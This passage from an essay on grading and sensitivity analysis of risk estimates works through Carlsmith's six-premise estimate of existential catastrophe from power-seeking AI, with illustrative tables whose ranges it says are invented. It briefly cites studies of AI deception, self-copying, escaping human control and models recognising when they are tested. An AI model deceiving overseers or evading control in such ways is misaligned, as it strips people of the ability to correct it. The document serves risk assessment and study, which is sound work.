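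## Comparing the methods on one estimate and writing the report

A government that has to rely on a poor estimate can still ask which parts are weakest and whether anyone could strengthen them in time. The table below gives the results for the six premises of Carlsmith's argument. Each swing is the change in the total, in percentage points, as the credence in that premise moves from one end of its range to the other. The last column shows how far, on average, an assessor might expect a year of new evidence and criticism to move the credence in either direction. The ranges and the figures in the last column are invented for illustration.

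| Premise and credence | Evidence grade | Range | Swing | Share of variance | Expected movement in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable, 65% | Moderate | 50–80% | 2.4 | 4% | 7 points |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them, 80% | Weak | 70–90% | 1.3 | 1% | 3 points |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build, 40% | Weak | 10–70% | 7.7 | 38% | 10 points |
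| 4. High-impact power-seeking, 65% | Weak | 45–85% | 3.2 | 6% | 4 points |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment, 40% | Weak | 10–70% | 7.7 | 38% | 6 points |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, 95% | Very weak | 90–100% | 0.5 | 0.2% | 4 points |

The methods largely agree in singling out premises 3 and 5, which have weak support, the widest ranges, and by far the largest swings and shares of variance. Premise 1 might move a point further than premise 5 in a year, but each point of movement in premise 1 changes the total less. The expected effect on the total is about 0.6 points for premise 1, 0.8 for premise 5 and 1.3 for premise 3.

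This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the swings and the shares of variance are both calculated from the ranges. If a range is wrong, its swing and share of variance will be wrong too. Only the grades and the expected movements are separate judgements, and they can conflict. For example, Premise 1 has the best grade but the second-largest expected movement.

Premise 6 ranks last on range, swing and variance, but has the worst grade. Its credence of 95% is expected to move by 4 points, which is about two-fifths of the largest average movement possible from 95%. Premise 3's expected movement is 10 points, but that is only about a fifth of its maximum.

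The 4 points also conflict with the range. If the credence is equally likely to end up anywhere from 90% to 100%, its average distance from 95% will be only 2.5 points, and the expected change over a single year can't be larger than that. An assessor who wrote down both figures would have to change one of them. The range is more likely to be wrong, since Carlsmith had hardly thought about the premise.

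### The diagnostic diagram

NUSAP, the system that scores the pedigree of numbers used in policy, includes a diagram that plots each input to a calculation by its influence and support. The vertical axis shows how much the input contributes to the spread of the result. The horizontal axis shows how strong the evidence for the input is, from strongest on the left to weakest on the right. The inputs to worry about are in the top right corner, because they have weak evidence and a large effect on the spread.

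In *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues drew the diagram for a Dutch estimate of the solvent vapour that paint gives off each year. The calculation had 14 inputs. On a strength scale from 0 to 1, the volume of imported paint scored 0.8 because it came from trade statistics, while the assumed share of solvent in that paint scored 0.3. A simulation put the annual total within 15% of 52,000 tonnes, with 95% confidence. In the diagram, the solvent share was the most problematic input, so a better figure for it would have improved the estimate more than better trade statistics would.

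The six premises can be arranged in the same way, with weaker support further to the right:

| Share of variance | Moderate support | Weak support | Very weak support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | | Premises 3 and 5 | |
| 1% to 6% | Premise 1 | Premises 2 and 4 | |
| 0.2% | | | Premise 6 |

Premises 3 and 5 are closest to the danger zone. The top left is empty because no premise combines strong evidence with a large contribution to the spread. An input there would be like the toss of a well-studied coin, where the uncertainty comes from chance and better knowledge won't remove it.

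Premise 6 is at the bottom right, where poor knowledge of an input usually matters little because the result hardly depends on it. But van der Sluijs and colleagues warn that people may also have modelled a poorly understood input badly, and that a better model of it would then affect the result more. This warning applies to premise 6, whose swing would be 2.7 points, more than premise 1's, if its range ran from 50% to 100%. An assessor should reconsider the range of any input in the bottom right before ignoring it.

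The diagram can also include assumptions about the structure of a calculation. For a Dutch forecast of how the growing season would change, van der Sluijs and colleagues listed 23 assumptions, and experts chose seven to review. They scored each on questions such as whether their colleagues would have made the same assumption and how many alternatives there were. The experts also had to judge how much each assumption affected the result, since testing one properly often means building a new model. The choice of climate model was one of the weakest assumptions. An assessor could treat Carlsmith's allowance of one or two points for omitted routes in the same way and plot it on the diagram beside the six premises.

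### A precise measurement multiplied by a guess

The comparison so far leaves out derivatives, which measure how much a small change in one component changes the total. A simpler example shows how badly they can mislead. Suppose a company estimates from thousands of trials that its filter misses 10% of dangerous requests to an AI system, with the true rate between 9% and 11%. The company guesses that a request that gets through has a 60% chance of leading to harm, but thinks the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 6% risk of harm from each dangerous request.

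| | Filter misses the request | The request then leads to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and range | 10% (9–11%) | 60% (20–100%) |
| Evidence grade | Strong | Very weak |
| Effect on the risk of adding one point | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Swing | 1.2 points | 8 points |
| Share of variance | 2% | 97% |

The derivative ranks the filter first only because 10% is the smaller number. The swing and the share of variance both rank the guess first. An engineer who wants to lower the risk should use the derivative, because cutting the miss rate from 10% to 5% would halve the risk, while lowering the guess by five percentage points would reduce the risk by only half a point. A researcher who wants a better estimate should study what happens after a request gets through. If the company called the filter "the most sensitive component" without explaining the term, it might spend its research budget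 on measuring the miss rate, the only number it already knows.

### A wide range that no research can narrow

Swings and shares of variance can mislead too. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if developers ignore a warning and people then fail to regain control. The chance that developers ignore the warning is 50%, with a range of 30% to 70%. A one-year study of how they have responded to past warnings would move that estimate to either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. The chance that people then fail to regain control is 40%, with a range of 10% to 70%. Nobody can test this without causing the catastrophe, so the assessor expects a year's work to move the estimate by only one percentage point. Multiplying the two estimates gives a total risk of 20%.

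Recovery has a swing of 30 points and accounts for 75% of the variance, while the warning has a swing of 16 points and accounts for 21%. But a year's research on recovery would move the total by only about half a point, while the study of warnings would move it by 4 points. If a government adopts a safeguard whenever the risk is above 18%, the study could change its decision, because a result of 40% would lower the total to 16%. Research on recovery would leave the total between 19.5% and 20.5%, so the government would still adopt the safeguard.

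The credence about recovery is therefore very resilient over any practical period, even though its support is weak. The diagnostic diagram would place it near the top right, making it look like a research priority. A reader who saw only the statement of resilience might make the opposite mistake and think the question was settled. The assessor therefore has to report the grade and the expected movement together. A government that sees both can stop waiting for better evidence and prepare for both a high and a low value.

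Some real components may be like this. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deception and the ability to copy itself. One of their criteria was whether a study's findings would hold outside the laboratory, and no study scored high on it. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous properties. For example, a realistic test of whether a system can spread across the internet would risk letting it do so. A permanently weak grade could then reflect a limit on safe experiments, and would be little evidence of whether the system has the ability.

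### Which question each method answers

The table scores each method on the three senses in which a component can drive a conclusion, and on effort and ease of abuse.

| Method | Effect of an equal change | Source of the spread | Change in a decision | Cost | Easiest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence grade | No | No | No | Minutes for one grader, days for a workshop | Choosing a lenient grader |
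| Derivative | Yes | No | Only if someone knows what an action would do | One division | Calling the smallest number the most important |
| Swing | No | Yes, one component at a time | Only if the threshold is known | A few multiplications | Narrowing an inconvenient range |
| Share of variance | No | Yes, including combinations | No | A formula or a simulation | Splitting a step to lower its rank |
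| Interval for the total | No | No | Shows whether any value in the interval could change it | Two multiplications | Raising the top of one range |
| Expected movement | No | No | Shows what people could learn in time | One careful judgement per component | Leaving out the period |
| Value of information | No | No | Yes | A threshold, costs and possible findings | Choosing a convenient threshold |

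Evidence grades show how far to trust the other rows, since a swing calculated from a guessed range is itself a guess, but they can't be used to answer any of the three questions. Calculating the value of information is the only way to answer the question about decisions completely, but it requires the most inputs, and most published estimates of AI risk provide none of them. For an estimate that isn't tied to a decision, grades, swings and expected movements are a good basic set, and an assessor can work out all three for six premises in an afternoon.

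Grading can take much more work than that. According to guidance from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, a NUSAP assessment can range from a sketch by one person to structured group discussions of every input, combined with a simulation. Van der Sluijs and colleagues held a workshop with 19 experts on an energy model with 300 variables. They cut these to 39 and grouped them into 18 sets, but the experts still had to split into three groups to discuss them. PBL considers the method suitable only for simple calculations with few inputs, although Van der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, say it also works on complex models. Six premises are few enough for the method on either view.

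Grades also depend on how strict the graders are. Uuk and colleagues judged it "weakly implausible" that AI systems have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their situation. Stricter scoring of the same studies would have made this "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and other researchers have since found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A grade should therefore come with a date and the name of whoever gave it.

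The purpose of an estimate affects how good the evidence has to be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests that a regulator enforcing a risk limit may need cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while someone choosing between safety measures may only need to know which helps more. The total for Carlsmith's premises can't show that the risk is below 5%, but it might still be good enough to compare two policies.

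### Published assessments that combine methods

Several AI risk assessments from 2025 and 2026 combine some of these methods. Murray and colleagues' nine cyberattack models combine simulated distributions with sensitivity analysis, but the data behind them are often poor. Attackers mostly reveal their successes, and sources can give widely different values for the same statistic. Murray and colleagues have an expert review every model and try to capture these doubts in the width of the ranges, so a wide range can mean either that the data are bad or that good data still leave the answer uncertain. A separate grade for the data behind each factor would distinguish the two.

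Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to keep logs that contain most of the information needed to draw a diagnostic diagram, but their summary report card gives only risk levels.

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence without estimating any probabilities. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. Deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, and they rated it "weakly plausible". They rated systems' ability to copy themselves "speculative" because the only two studies of it had opposite results.

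These labels combine the direction of the evidence with its strength, so a reader could easily take "weakly plausible" to mean "unlikely". Uuk and colleagues warn against this reading and say the label means that there is supporting evidence with serious limitations. They also label loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", but they do not model how the eight properties jointly contribute to it, so the labels can't show which property most needs study. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* goes further and gives no probability of extinction, on the grounds that each step towards it needs its own evidence. That avoids false precision, but a government deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost would still have to supply a probability.

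More elaborate methods are not always better. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a series of increasingly elaborate methods that Paté-Cornell set out in 1996. The first identifies the worst case, and the last produces a family of curves that show the probability of different amounts of harm and how confident the assessor is in each probability. For a single event like the one Carlsmith considers, the last method roughly amounts to a second-order distribution. This distribution is easy to compute, but if the ranges used to build it are guesses, it adds no evidence to them.

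### A specimen report

A short report of Carlsmith's estimate could read as follows:

> In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that AI systems beyond human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He later raised it to more than 10%. The 5% is the product of six probabilities. If all six were at the low ends of their ranges, the product would be 0.14%, and if all were at the high ends, it would be 30%, but both extremes are unlikely. Catastrophes that skip one of the six steps might add a percentage point or two. Most of the spread comes from two steps. One is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (40%, range 10–70%), and the other is that serious damage grows into permanent disempowerment (40%, same range). Both estimates rest on argument, with little data. A year's research might move the first by 10 points and the second by 6. The last step, that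 disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is at 95% but has had very little scrutiny.

The specimen gives the best guess before the interval so that readers don't take the midpoint as the estimate. It leaves out derivatives and shares of variance because "most of the spread" is enough for a general reader. A report for a government considering a particular safeguard should also give the level of risk at which the safeguard is worthwhile, and identify which steps could move the total across that level.

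The ranges and expected movements in the specimen are invented, so a real assessor would have to replace them and explain what the new ones mean. Murray and colleagues, for example, explain in their methodology paper that their ranges express the experts' lack of knowledge, assuming the model is right, and not how much the quantity itself varies from case to case.

### Checking someone else's estimate

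Most faults in a decomposed estimate leave a sign that a reader can find without redoing the calculation.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Later steps don't take the earlier ones as given | The reasons for a later number would still make sense if someone deleted the earlier steps |
| Steps share evidence or a cause | The same argument supports two steps, or a simulation draws every component separately without discussing links |
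| Routes are missing | The total appears as "the risk", with no allowance for catastrophes that skip a step |
| There are too many steps for the evidence | Many steps have exact figures and no data, and merging two of them changes the total |
| The ranges have no clear meaning | Nothing explains whether the ends are limits or percentiles, or whose uncertainty they describe |
| A range is too narrow | The narrowest range belongs to the step with the shortest discussion |
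| The headline uses the wrong average | It is a median or geometric mean, and far below the ordinary mean |
| The "key driver" has no stated purpose | The ranking doesn't say whether it is for reducing the risk, improving the estimate or making a decision |
| Weak evidence has become a low probability | The text moves from "there is little evidence for this" to "this is unlikely" |

Links between steps take the most work to check, because the number of pairs grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that five components form ten pairs and ten form 45, and that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at helping the software avoid detection. Carlsmith's six premises form 15 pairs. An auditor who can't examine them all should start with premises 3 and 5, which have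 the widest ranges, because a link between them affects the total most.

Workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help compare safety measures, but a company can't use one to show that its system is safe enough. The participants also doubted that adding detail helps when data are scarce, since a finely divided model may look accurate while depending heavily on guesses.

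Carlsmith's own report does well on most of the list. He states that each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, calls the total a lower bound, and tries a version with fewer steps. One weakness is that the footnote where he varies all six premises gives the totals but not the low and high values behind them, so a reader can't tell from it which premise moved the total most.

An auditor with time for one calculation can build a rough second model and check whether it ranks the options in the same order. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. In the earlier examples, a research programme that takes 5 points off premise 3 reduces Carlsmith's six-premise total by 0.64 points, and a regulation that takes 10 points off premise 4 reduces it by 0.79. In his three-premise version, the programme reduces the total by 0.65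 points, and a regulation that makes the same proportional cut to the last step reduces it by 0.70. The regulation has the larger effect in both versions, but the difference in the shorter one is so small that the choice should probably depend on what each option costs.
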